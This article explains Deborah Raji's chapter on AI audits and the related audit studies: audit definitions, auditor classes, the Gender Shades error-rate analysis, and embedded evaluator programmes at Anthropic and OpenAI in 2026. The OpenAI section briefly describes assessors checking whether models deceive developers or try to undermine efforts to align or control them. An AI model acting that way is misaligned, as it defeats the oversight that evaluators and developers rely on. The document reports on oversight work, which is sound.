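# Deborah Raji's "The Anatomy of AI Audits" and the audit studies she wrote with Joy Buolamwini

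## The chapter, its author and what counts as an audit

An AI audit is an independent assessment of a named AI system against stated expectations, and its purpose is to hold someone accountable for the result. Employers use AI systems to screen applicants, hospitals use them to decide which patients get extra care, and police forces use them to match faces. The people affected can rarely check whether such a system works, or whether it works as well for them as for others. Companies test the systems they build, but they choose the tests and decide what to publish, so an audit has someone else assess the system.

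"The Anatomy of AI Audits: Form, Process, and Consequences", by the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji, is a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, a 49-chapter volume on how societies can direct the use of AI. The chapter's text and abstract were unavailable, so the arguments below come from the papers named beside them, most of which Raji co-wrote.

### Publication and authorship

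The chapter's date depends on the version. Oxford University Press put the handbook's articles online as they passed review, before printing the book, and the catalogue record in Princeton University Library's *The Oxford handbook of AI governance* (2022) describes a volume still in development. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, cite Raji's chapter as a 2023 publication. The hardback came out in April 2024, according to a book-trade listing, Bookwire's *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024), and Purdue's *Virtual Book Launch* (2024) advertised an online event for it on 22 April. Raji's CV dates the chapter to 2024. The 31 October 2025 date in Oxford University Press' *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2025) is for the Indian edition.

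Raji is the sole author of "The Anatomy of AI Audits." Oxford University Press lists it under her name alone, as chapter 25. Her CV and the older *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, Table of Contents*, where it is numbered 5.3, also list only her. The chapter is sometimes credited to Joy Buolamwini as well, probably because she and Raji wrote several of the best-known papers on AI audits together, some before the chapter and some around the same time. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and campaign group.

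Raji has worked both inside and outside companies. Her CV lists her as a student researcher with Google's Ethical AI team from 2018 to 2019, then at the Partnership on AI, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. From 2022 to 2025 she led a Mozilla Foundation team on open-source tools for auditors while working on a doctorate at Berkeley. The handbook's editors placed her chapter in the section on assessment and implementation, next to a chapter on transparency. Theodore Lechterman discusses the concept of accountability in a separate chapter.

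### Four conditions

By the time the chapter appeared, "audit" had become a loose term. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini complained in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) that AI audits "remain poorly defined", which lets a company announce that its product has passed an audit without anyone knowing what the audit involved. Birhane, Steed, Raji and two colleagues needed a stricter definition for their survey *AI auditing* (2024), because they had to decide which papers in conference proceedings from 2018 to 2022 were audits, and they ended up with 341.

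They define an audit as "any independent assessment of an identified audit target" that checks the target against "articulated expectations" and has accountability as its stated or implied aim. The audit target is the system under examination and the organisation behind it.

Independence means operational distance from the people who engineered the system. The auditor can work inside the company, work for it under contract or have no tie to it. Birhane and colleagues accept an in-house team if it is separate enough from the builders. They also accept hired consultants, and they count as an audit the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility's review of Google's celebrity face-recognition system, which it did on Google's behalf before release. Engineers who run accuracy checks on their own model the week before launch are not auditing it, however careful they are. The definition is still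 permissive, because it includes cases where only the audit process is distinct from the engineering process, so a firm can call a good deal of in-house checking an audit.

The target of an audit has to be a specific thing that exists, ideally a system in use. A fairness paper in which researchers train an invented model to show that some bias can arise does not qualify, because nobody sells or runs that model and so nobody can be held accountable for it. Auditors can, however, test a stand-in for the target. One audit of Proctorio, a program that watches students during online exams, tested OpenCV, the open-source vision software on which the product is built. Auditors often have to work this way because most companies do not disclose their training data. This makes the inference weaker, since a fault in OpenCV is a fault in Proctorio only to the extent that the company uses the faulty component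 unmodified.

There must also be a yardstick. The expectations can be as vague as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, which compares the rate at which a hiring procedure selects each group with the rate for the most successful group:

impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) ÷ (highest selection rate of any group)

A ratio of pass rates below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. If a tool passes 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, which is below the threshold. An auditor who applies this rule tests the tool against a standard, while a researcher who reports the two pass rates with no view about what gap would be tolerable only describes the tool. The standard doesn't have to come from law or concern fairness. Birhane and colleagues also count audits of performance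 and safety, and they give Raji and Buolamwini's own work on face-analysis products as a case in which the auditors declared the norm themselves.

The last requirement is that an audit aim at accountability. Its assessment has to feed into a judgement with consequences for the system or for those responsible for it. The survey gives *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) as an example of work that doesn't qualify. This much-cited theoretical paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposes a mathematical definition of fair treatment but doesn't evaluate any particular product. Two books from 2018 do qualify, though neither author presents her work as an audit: Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, on racism in search engines, and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, on automated decisions about the poor.

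This last condition seems the shakiest of the four. The aim may be implicit, so whoever applies the definition has to infer it from the work, and two readers may disagree. In the survey, the word "accountability" appears in only 14% of the abstracts of studies that audited a product, model or algorithm, and in 9% of those that audited a dataset. Authors may state their purpose later in the paper, but it looks as if the surveyors included a fair number of the 341 papers based on their own judgment of each paper's purpose.

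Other writers drop the condition. Cen and Alur define auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system against predetermined criteria, which includes a company examining itself for security holes. Their definition is closer to everyday usage, but the stricter one has a clear advantage for Raji's subject. If accountability is part of an audit's purpose, then whether the audit succeeded depends on more than whether its measurements were right.

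### Benchmarks and impact assessments

Two other kinds of evaluation resemble audits. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers run on many models to compare them. The resulting ranking does not establish what score is good enough for a given use, or who must act if a model falls below it. The same items can serve in an audit if someone uses them to test a named product and holds its maker to the result. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in *Gender Shades* (2018), using a set of face photographs to test commercial products that guess a person's gender. A benchmark can also be audited itself, as when researchers examined the contents of the image collection ImageNet.

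An impact assessment is an organisation's account of the harm its system might do and of its plans to prevent that harm. The difference is partly one of scope. CDT (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, arranges assessments along a range. At one end is an open search for possible harms, including ones nobody has yet foreseen, and at the other a test for one specific harm or one procedural requirement. Impact assessments tend towards the open end and audits towards the specific one. In law there is a second difference, in who does the work, and it shows in the statutes that Cen and Alur compare:

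| Law | Requirement | Who carries it out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (2016) | Impact assessment covering purposes, risks to people's rights, and safeguards | The organisation that controls the data, sometimes with outside help | Before high-risk processing, and again when the risk changes |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) | Impact assessment by questionnaire: 51 questions on risk, 34 on mitigation | The federal body that uses the system | Before the system goes into production, then on a schedule |
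| New York City Local Law 144 (2021) | Bias audit of automated hiring tools, with a public summary | An independent auditor | Before first use, then yearly |
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | Audit of very large platforms and search engines for compliance with their duties under the Act | An independent auditor, for at most ten years in a row | Yearly |

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess the risks of their own services and an outside auditor to check whether they have met their duties, so the company's assessment becomes part of what the auditor examines. Cen and Alur classify all four laws as audit requirements. Under Birhane and colleagues' definition, a Canadian ministry that fills in its own questionnaire has carried out an audit only if the staff who answer it are separate from the team that built the system.

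### Two older kinds of audit

AI auditors took the word "audit" and much of their method from two largely unrelated practices. The older is financial auditing. In 1844 the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required directors to give investors audited accounts, at a time when shareholders increasingly owned firms that other people ran. The basic procedure has stayed the same since. Management makes a claim about the state of the business, and an outsider checks it against the records and accounting standards, then signs an opinion on which investors can rely. Cen and Alur point out that auditors are themselves supervised, by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States and the Financial Reporting Council in Britain.

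All of this depends on the firm keeping books that an outsider can check. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) discusses a remark by the accounting scholar Michael Power, that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable". For an AI system, the counterpart would be records of the training data, design decisions and test results. If a company never kept them, its auditor has little to examine beyond the system's outputs.

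The second practice comes from social scientists who test for discrimination. In a well-known 2004 study, which Cen and Alur use as their example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, some with white-sounding names and others with Black-sounding ones. The white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the two sets of résumés were otherwise alike on average, so the gap measures how employers responded to the name. The researchers didn't need employers' consent or access to their files. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed similar methods for detecting discrimination on internet platforms, where a researcher can often send queries and record the results without knowing anything about the code.

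These traditions conflict. A financial auditor depends on the firm's cooperation and, if all goes well, increases confidence in the firm. A discrimination tester usually arrives unannounced to look for evidence of wrongdoing. Raji has done both kinds of audit work. Her face-analysis studies with Buolamwini resemble the résumé test, while the internal audit procedure she wrote with Google colleagues borrows from finance, aerospace and medical devices.

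She has also warned against borrowing the technique without the institutions around it. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed how audits work in other fields and concluded that a turn to audits alone is "unlikely to achieve actual algorithmic accountability". They called for attention to the design of the system in which third-party auditors, those with no contract with the audit target, work. The résumé study, for example, could expose discrimination but could not make an employer change anything.

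### The works in order

The chapter came in the middle of a series of papers, and the later ones often address problems encountered in the earlier ones. The dates come from Raji's CV and the references of Birhane and colleagues.

- 2018: *Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru, without Raji, measured how often commercial products misjudged the gender of different groups of people.
- 2019: *Actionable Auditing*, by Raji and Buolamwini, asked what companies did after an audit had named them in public.
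- 2020: *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji and eight others, most of them at Google, set out a procedure for audits inside a company.
- 2020: *Saving Face*, by Raji, Buolamwini and four others, examined the ethical problems that audits of face recognition themselves create.
- 2022: *Who Audits the Auditors?*, with Sasha Costanza-Chock as first author, surveyed the people who do this work and made recommendations to lawmakers.
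- 2022: *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, by Raji and Buolamwini, returned to the 2019 study in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine.
- 2023: *Change from the Outside*, by Raji, Costanza-Chock and Buolamwini, made the case for credible third-party audits in a UNESCO volume, and the 2024 survey cites it for its definition of an AI audit.
- 2024: Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, with Raji but not Buolamwini, looked for gaps in the tools that auditors use.

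## Form: who conducts the audit and for whom

*Who Audits the Auditors?* sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation behind the system. The organisation's own employees carry out first-party audits, and contractors it hires carry out second-party audits. Researchers, journalists or campaign groups who have no contract with it carry out third-party audits. An outside researcher and a company's own review team can run the same test on the same hiring tool and get the same numbers, but only the researcher can publish them without the company's permission.

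### The three classes

Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter all had first-party audit teams when the paper came out in 2022. These teams can read the code, inspect the training data and talk to the engineers, and they are well placed to get faults repaired. But their employers rarely tell the public what the teams found or whether anyone acted on it. Amazon was an exception in 2018, when it made headlines by abandoning a hiring algorithm that an internal review had found to discriminate against women. Sometimes an internal audit never starts. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, told the authors that company lawyers would not allow internal audits because the lawyers wanted to keep plausible deniability about harm.

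The paper's two main examples of second-party audits involve companies that sell software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics hired researchers Wilson and Mislove, who examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data and presented their full method and results at an academic conference. The company then marketed the work as a "third-party audit". Many members of the conference's community objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several pymetrics employees were co-authors. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, which read its documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. HireVue put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results. In both cases, much of the controversy came from what the client did with the finished audit.

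The best-known third-party audit is an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica found that the scores wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. It didn't need anyone's consent to publish this, but outsiders have more trouble getting data, and collecting it can expose them to prosecution. A journalist who gathers data automatically from websites told the authors that the biggest barrier was probably the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law that can make it a crime to break a site's terms of service. A federal court ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the Act, but the journalist still worried about prosecution because courts disagree.

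| | First-party | Second-party | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | The company | The company, as client | The auditor |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The auditor's employer or donors |
| What the auditor can see | Code, data and staff | What the contract allows | Outputs, public records, collected data |
| Who controls publication | The company | Usually the company | The auditor |
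| What typically goes wrong | Findings stay inside | The client hides or oversells the report | The auditor lacks data or fears legal action |

The labels fit individual audits better than they fit auditors, because some groups that conduct third-party audits also conduct second-party audits under contract to companies or government agencies.

### The field scan

*Who Audits the Auditors?* catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that conduct AI audits or do closely related work. It draws on interviews with ten leading figures and a survey sent to contacts at all 189 organisations, which received 152 replies. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit. Of those, 12 described themselves as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party. These add up to 39, and people could choose more than one role, so at least 17 of the 56 chose none of the three.

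The survey sample leans towards the researchers' own community. Ninety respondents were in the United States, while Africa, Asia and South America had one auditor each. When asked for "best in class" auditors, six respondents gave the names Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji, though Buolamwini and Raji were running the survey. The figures represent a mostly American research community in the early 2020s fairly well, but they are a weaker guide to commercial auditing elsewhere.

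Only 7% of auditors in that community used a standardised framework and set of tools, and 38% used none of the ready-made audit tools the survey listed. Three-quarters of all respondents described regulation of audits as "not or barely present", and 1% thought it sufficient.

Auditors also favoured openness more than they practised it. Most (82%) agreed in principle that they should publish results or at least some documentation, but of 43 auditors asked in the survey to link to their audit process, seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Several said that client confidentiality stopped them. Similarly, 19 of 46 auditors (41%) called it critical to involve those most at risk of harm, but only two linked to a method that showed such involvement. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), a later interview study of 34 people in seven countries, also found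 that audits tended to lack robust stakeholder involvement and external reporting, which makes it less likely that the gaps in the earlier survey came from its sample alone.

No first-party auditor reported lacking necessary data or technical access, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. Half of the third-party auditors always disclosed their results, while 30% of the first- and second-party auditors did so half the time or less. These groups are tiny. The 58% is seven people out of twelve, so a single answer would move it by eight points. Still, hired auditors reported no better access than outsiders, so a contract evidently does not guarantee that the client will provide what the audit needs.

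Auditors of every kind had trouble getting anyone to act on their findings. Of 43 who answered, 28 said they had no commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 80% of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made. They ranked cost and companies' reluctance to be audited as their two biggest barriers.

### Rival definitions

Raji's papers do not use the labels in the table consistently. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues define the second party as a contractual counterparty of the audit target. That could include a customer who inspects a supplier's product, which is roughly how quality managers have long used the term. When quality managers speak of a third-party audit, a certification body often conducts it, and the company seeking the certificate pays for it.

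*Outsider Oversight* also says that people do not conventionally call the work of watchdogs auditing. The watchdogs it lists are regulators, academics, civil society groups, investigative journalists and specialised law firms, nearly the same groups that *Who Audits the Auditors?* presents as third-party auditors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* also departs from its own definitions once, when it describes New York's hiring-audit law as requiring "third-party audits". By those definitions, an auditor hired by an employer or software vendor to satisfy the law would be a second-party auditor.

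In their survey, Birhane and colleagues classify auditors only by whether they have a contract with the audit target. Those who do are internal, whether they are employees or hired consultants, and everyone else is external. In finance, by contrast, an accounting firm that a company hires to check its books is called an external auditor.

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the yearly platform audits, makes each platform pay its own "independent auditors". The platform must give the auditing firm access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions. The Act tries to secure the firm's independence by barring fees that depend on the result. The firm also cannot have sold the platform non-audit services on the matters under audit in the previous twelve months, and it must promise not to do so in the following twelve. The platform publishes the report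 and may remove confidential information from it. The firm counts as independent under the Act, external to an accountant, second-party in the 2022 classification and internal to Birhane and colleagues.

Article 40 separately lets academic researchers apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's data, to study the risks its service poses to society. They must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. If the regulator approves, it can require the platform to supply the data. The researchers must disclose who funds the work and publish the results free of charge. This is third-party work, because the platform doesn't hire the researchers or set the question, but they can get better access than the table shows for third parties. Outsiders have poor access because companies choose not to grant more and the law doesn't require it, and legislators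 can change that.

A government that counts hired firms as external can say that Article 37 alone puts platforms under external scrutiny. Under Birhane and colleagues' definition, Article 37 provides no external scrutiny, so the public has to rely on Article 40 and on outsiders who gather their own data. Their definition draws attention to the power a client has over its auditor. But it also groups an accounting firm bound by conflict-of-interest rules with the platform's own staff, which seems too coarse for judging whether those rules work.

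### METR inside Anthropic

Recent arrangements at AI companies fit the three classes even less well. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access close to that of the company's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic had already pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", but METR's team is internal by Birhane and colleagues' definition.

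Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news blog's summary of METR's first report, says that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. METR has accepted compute credits from AI companies before, according to a passage from its website quoted in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*.

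Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes as covering "certain sensitive findings". On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of work that began in August, before the announcement. For this assessment Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster.

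METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. It also had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was closer to an ordinary audit because it checked a claim by the company. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic allowed this unwelcome judgement to be published but held back much of the evidence behind the main report.

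How much redaction matters depends on how far readers can trust a judgement they cannot check. Accounting standards let investors trust a financial audit in this way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nothing comparable exists for the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring it, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. If Cotra is right, redaction matters more here than it would in finance.

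METR's position doesn't match any single column of the table. The team has a first-party auditor's access but, like a third-party auditor, takes no money from Anthropic. Their agreement lets Anthropic edit METR's evidence, so the arrangement fails the 2022 paper's test for a third-party audit. The term "contractor" also fits poorly, because METR takes no fee.

Some critics think independence requires more than this. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the October announcement that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from the audit. The point about revocation seems stronger, because Anthropic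 invited METR in voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners.

Anthropic's other arrangement is easier to classify. In September it named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist. The direct payment makes this a second-party audit, but Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Article 37's bar on non-audit services concerns what an auditor sells to a platform, so a rule for this case would also have to consider what the auditor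 buys from the company it audits.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September 2026. The programme that followed on 16 November, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It brings in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The programme's protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

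The assessors' announcements show how much the scope varies. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for signs that models try to undermine efforts to align or control them or their successors. They will examine training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce will therefore check the quality of a first-party evaluation, much as a financial auditor checks a firm's internal controls.

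Birhane and colleagues would class all four organisations as internal auditors because they have signed agreements with OpenAI, whether or not they are paid. The 2022 classification would not count them as third-party auditors for the same reason. They also have less freedom to investigate than the ideal first-party auditor. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but called the assessors credible and their investigations valuable.

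An audit with a restricted scope can miss faults that appear only in particular places. In September Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for giving evaluators the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model come too late. A model may cause harm inside the company long before release, and some risks lie in the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo's pilot covers several of these areas but limits what the team may see. Apollo secured the right to explain these limits publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency" and describes as essential to the pilot.

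Apollo and OpenAI have already worked together on stress-testing OpenAI's methods for preventing deceptive behaviour. That experience probably makes Apollo a better assessor, but it may also leave Apollo assessing methods that its own earlier work helped to shape. A party label cannot settle whether this is a conflict of interest, but a rule like the one in Article 37 would at least require someone to decide whether the earlier work counted as a service to the client.

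### The case against the labels, and for them

These arrangements support a serious objection to the typology: each label combines several facts that can vary independently, including who pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, who can cut the report and who can end the arrangement. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, yet Anthropic can redact its evidence. The platform pays an Article 37 auditor, under rules meant to keep the fee from influencing the result. The labels also leave out scope, whereas CDT sorts assessments by how widely they search for harm. A third-party audit can consist of a single test, while an internal review can cover the whole system.

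The labels are still useful. The AI Now Institute says they help distinguish the "entities and incentives at play", and the field scan gives that view some support, since first-party auditors had the best access and third-party auditors disclosed most freely. The labels are also short enough to use in a law or a contract. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on AI policy, warns that people can lose months or years to arguments over key terms that nobody has defined. Agreed definitions also make misleading claims easier to challenge. Critics of pymetrics could point to the funding and the co-authors because they already had an idea of what "third-party" meant.

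On balance, the labels work best as defaults that the auditor then qualifies. A reader who sees "second-party" should expect that the client had some say over the report. The report should then state who paid, what the auditor asked to see but did not get, and what the client removed. METR already provides some of this information in its redaction summary, a few sentences at the top of its assessment.

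## Process: how an audit is carried out

Ojewale and colleagues divide an audit into seven stages. The auditor looks for harms, chooses a standard to test against, gets whatever evidence the company will share, collects the rest independently, measures how the system performs, reports the result, and campaigns for a response. Someone then has to judge the system, which can lead to consequences or send the auditor back to look for more harms. Commercial audits seem to follow a similar order, since interviewees in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* described audits that follow the stages of a financial audit.

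The seven stages came from a study of tools, which the team defined to include checklists and guidebooks as well as software. Between August 2022 and September 2023 they collected 390 tools and sorted them by purpose. They also held 27 interviews with 35 people at 24 organisations in North America and Europe. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop abstract that draws on the same interviews, gives the number of tools as over 400.

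| Stage | What the auditor does | Example of a tool | Tools found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finds systems and harms worth investigating | AI Incident Database | 45 |
| Standards | Decides what to test against | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist | 194 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Uses access that the system's operator provides | Google's AI Test Kitchen | 13 |
| Data collection | Gathers evidence by other means | Selenium, which automates a web browser | 43 |
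| Performance analysis | Measures and explains the system's behaviour | IBM's AI Fairness 360 | 126 |
| Audit communication | Presents the findings to a wider audience | Google's Facets | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organises pressure for a response | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub | 14 |

These counts add up to 437, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. The running text of the 2024 preprint gives slightly lower counts. Ojewale and colleagues class the four stages from standards to performance analysis as evaluation, which gives 376 evaluation tools and 61 others, a ratio of about six to one. The ratio falls to three to one without the standards row, which includes some 75 statements of principle that can't be used to measure anything.

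Both communication tools draw charts of datasets. An auditor can write a report in a word processor, so a shortage of special software may not matter much here. Ojewale and colleagues also found no public registry of audit reports, which seems a more serious gap because it makes it harder for auditors to find and learn from each other's work.

### Finding a harm and choosing a standard

Outside auditors often begin without knowing which AI systems are in use. Incident databases help, but most of their entries are second-hand reports of harm that has already happened. Many of the interviewees wanted to involve the people a system affects, who may notice problems that an auditor wouldn't think to test for. For example, Twitter ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults, on its image-cropping algorithm, and Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*,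 designed audit tools with educators in Hawai'i. Interviewees also worried about consulting communities for show, without paying them or changing anything in response.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) addressed a gap in earlier testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested nine programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and all of them did worse on women, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. NIST had also used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Meanwhile, American police were searching face-recognition networks that covered at least 117 million people. Guessing gender is a different task from matching a suspect's face, so errors in guessing gender are only a reason to suspect errors in matching faces. Buolamwini and Gebru left the other tasks to future work.

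The auditor also needs a standard. Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees had plenty of standards to choose from but found many vague, and one asked, "What are we auditing for?" Only 8% of the standards tools came with any code or data. An auditor at a large technology company suggested that regulators write their guidance in three layers: a legal minimum, technically precise ways companies should meet it, and best practices that the most capable companies could adopt.

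*Gender Shades* applies the norm that a product should work about equally well for every group, but sets no threshold for how large a gap is tolerable. This hardly mattered because the gaps it found were so large. An auditor who found a gap of two percentage points would have to decide whether it was acceptable without guidance from the paper.

### Building the test set

Buolamwini and Gebru could only submit photographs to the products they tested and read the results. The companies did not disclose their training data or their accuracy on existing gender tests. The audit therefore depended on having suitable photographs. Two established collections contained mostly people with lighter skin, who made up 79.6% of IJB-A, an American government set designed to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience, a set made for testing gender classification.

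So they built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had relatively equal numbers of men and women, and the African and Nordic members contrasted strongly in skin colour. The members were also public figures whose portraits governments had posted online under permissive licences.

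Three people, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled every face for gender and skin type, and a dermatologist supplied the definitive skin labels. They used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred it to racial categories because these differ between countries and cover a wide range of skin colours. They then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", so that a face labelled one type off would usually stay in the same group. The gender labels came from names, titles and appearance, and had only two values because the products return only two. The set was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

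In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. They chose Microsoft and IBM for their large market shares and public demonstrations. They added Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asian developers worked better on Asian faces, and Western systems on Western faces. Google had no public gender classifier to test.

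Few auditors get their data this easily. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that the programs that collect data from websites "break all the time", and a government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant. Companies can also retaliate. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. The company suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, but backtracked after the Commission called the statement inaccurate.

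People who apply to a company for access often have to explain in advance what they want to study, which gives the company a chance to prepare. The same journalist preferred to work from the outside because a system's outputs are what affect people's lives. *Gender Shades* is good evidence for that view.

### Measuring errors by group

The error rate here is the share of faces to which the product gave the wrong gender.

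| Product, 2017 | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The paper's best-known comparison, 34.7% for darker-skinned women against 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, uses the highest error rate for each group, and the two rates come from different companies. IBM's own gap was slightly wider, at 34.7% against 0.3%. All these figures are for products sold in 2017.

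An overall error rate is an average of the subgroup error rates, weighted by how many of each group are in the test:

overall error rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the faces × group's error rate)

For IBM on the parliament portraits, this gives:

(0.213 × 34.7%) + (0.250 × 12.0%) + (0.233 × 7.1%) + (0.303 × 0.3%) ≈ 12.1%

Now suppose that IBM's product made errors at the same rates on a set with the make-up of IJB-A, where only 4.4% of the people are darker-skinned women and 59.4% are lighter-skinned men:

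(0.044 × 34.7%) + (0.160 × 12.0%) + (0.202 × 7.1%) + (0.594 × 0.3%) ≈ 5.1%

The product hasn't changed, and it still misclassifies more than a third of darker-skinned women, but its overall error rate has fallen by more than half. A company that tested only on the second set could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

(The paper calls its error rate one minus the "positive predictive value", which normally refers to how often a particular answer is right. The IBM figures add up correctly only as the share of each group that the product misclassified, so the label looks like a slip.)

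Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large. The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, so the sampling error on IBM's 34.7% error rate for them is around six points either way. Photograph quality was a more serious worry, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the South African portraits, which were consistent and showed members with a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, with error rates for darker-skinned women of 23.8% for Microsoft, 33.1% for IBM and 36.0% for Face++. None of the three products misclassified any lighter-skinned South African women, but there were only about 27, so those perfect scores are weak evidence.

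The audit could not establish why the products failed. Darker skin may itself have caused the errors, or it may have been correlated with face shapes and gender presentations that were rare in the training data. An auditor would need access to the training data or the model to distinguish between these explanations.

Auditors with more access still face doubts about their methods. The most popular performance-analysis tool that Ojewale and colleagues found on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's answer. Official guidance often recommends SHAP, but they cite research arguing that these estimates are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for deciding whether a procedure was fair. The whole collection included only two tools for qualitative analysis.

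### Publishing, and the problems it creates

Buolamwini and Gebru named the three companies, published the error rates and offered the face set for download. They made fairly general demands, asking the companies to close the gaps and to let customers adjust the threshold at which the software classifies a face as male or female. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that auditors make more specific demands, such as a recall or a change to the terms of service, because earlier research suggests that concrete demands affect how companies respond.

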